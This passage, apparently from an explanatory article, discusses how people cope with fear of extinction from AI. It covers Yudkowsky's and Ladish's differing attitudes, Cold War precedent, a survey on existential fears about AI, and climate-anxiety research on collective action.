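Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts as about one unit on the scale, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second saves about 17 times as many lives on average. People who see almost no hope therefore still have something they can achieve. The scale makes little difference to what they should do, because the action that most raises the chance of survival also most raises the odds.

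Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from cheering themselves up with unlikely assumptions. A plan that needs three independent lucky breaks, each with a 20% chance, works less than 1% of the time, and people who assume all three may neglect something more useful. Jeffrey Ladish worried that talk of dignified death would discourage people, and replied with a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player, who should play as if it will come. Both men want people to keep working for survival. They disagree largely about which attitude will keep people working, and that probably varies from person to person.

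*You will be OK*, written for anxious young people in the same community, advises them to concentrate on the possible futures they can affect and not dwell on the rest. It points to the generation of Americans and Russians who grew up under the threat of nuclear war and still got on with their lives. newellstreet reviewed earlier scares, including the millennium bug and the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole, and found that only nuclear weapons had caused a comparably lasting fear of extinction among experts. newellstreet credits diplomacy with preventing nuclear war. The Cold War is therefore a good precedent for living normally under a threat, but not for assuming that the threat will go away without anyone's effort.

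There is still little research on anxiety about AI. In a 2024 study in Frontiers in Psychiatry, Alkhalifah and colleagues gave 300 people a questionnaire about existential fears. They reported that 96% feared death from AI, 93% worried about meaninglessness and 79% felt a sense of emptiness. Far fewer people tell pollsters they are worried about extinction, so these figures probably reflect the sample and the wording of the questions. Agreeing with a statement about fear also doesn't mean someone has an anxiety disorder, and the study didn't test what helps people with these fears.

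Research on climate anxiety may indicate whether taking action helps people who fear AI. Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students in 2022 and found that climate anxiety was less strongly linked to symptoms of depression among those who took part in collective action. They found no such difference for individual action, such as recycling. Joining a group may have protected the students, or those who were coping better may have been more likely to join. Anyone whose fear of AI regularly stops them sleeping or working should get the help they would seek for any other severe anxiety, and they don't need to settle their p(doom) first.
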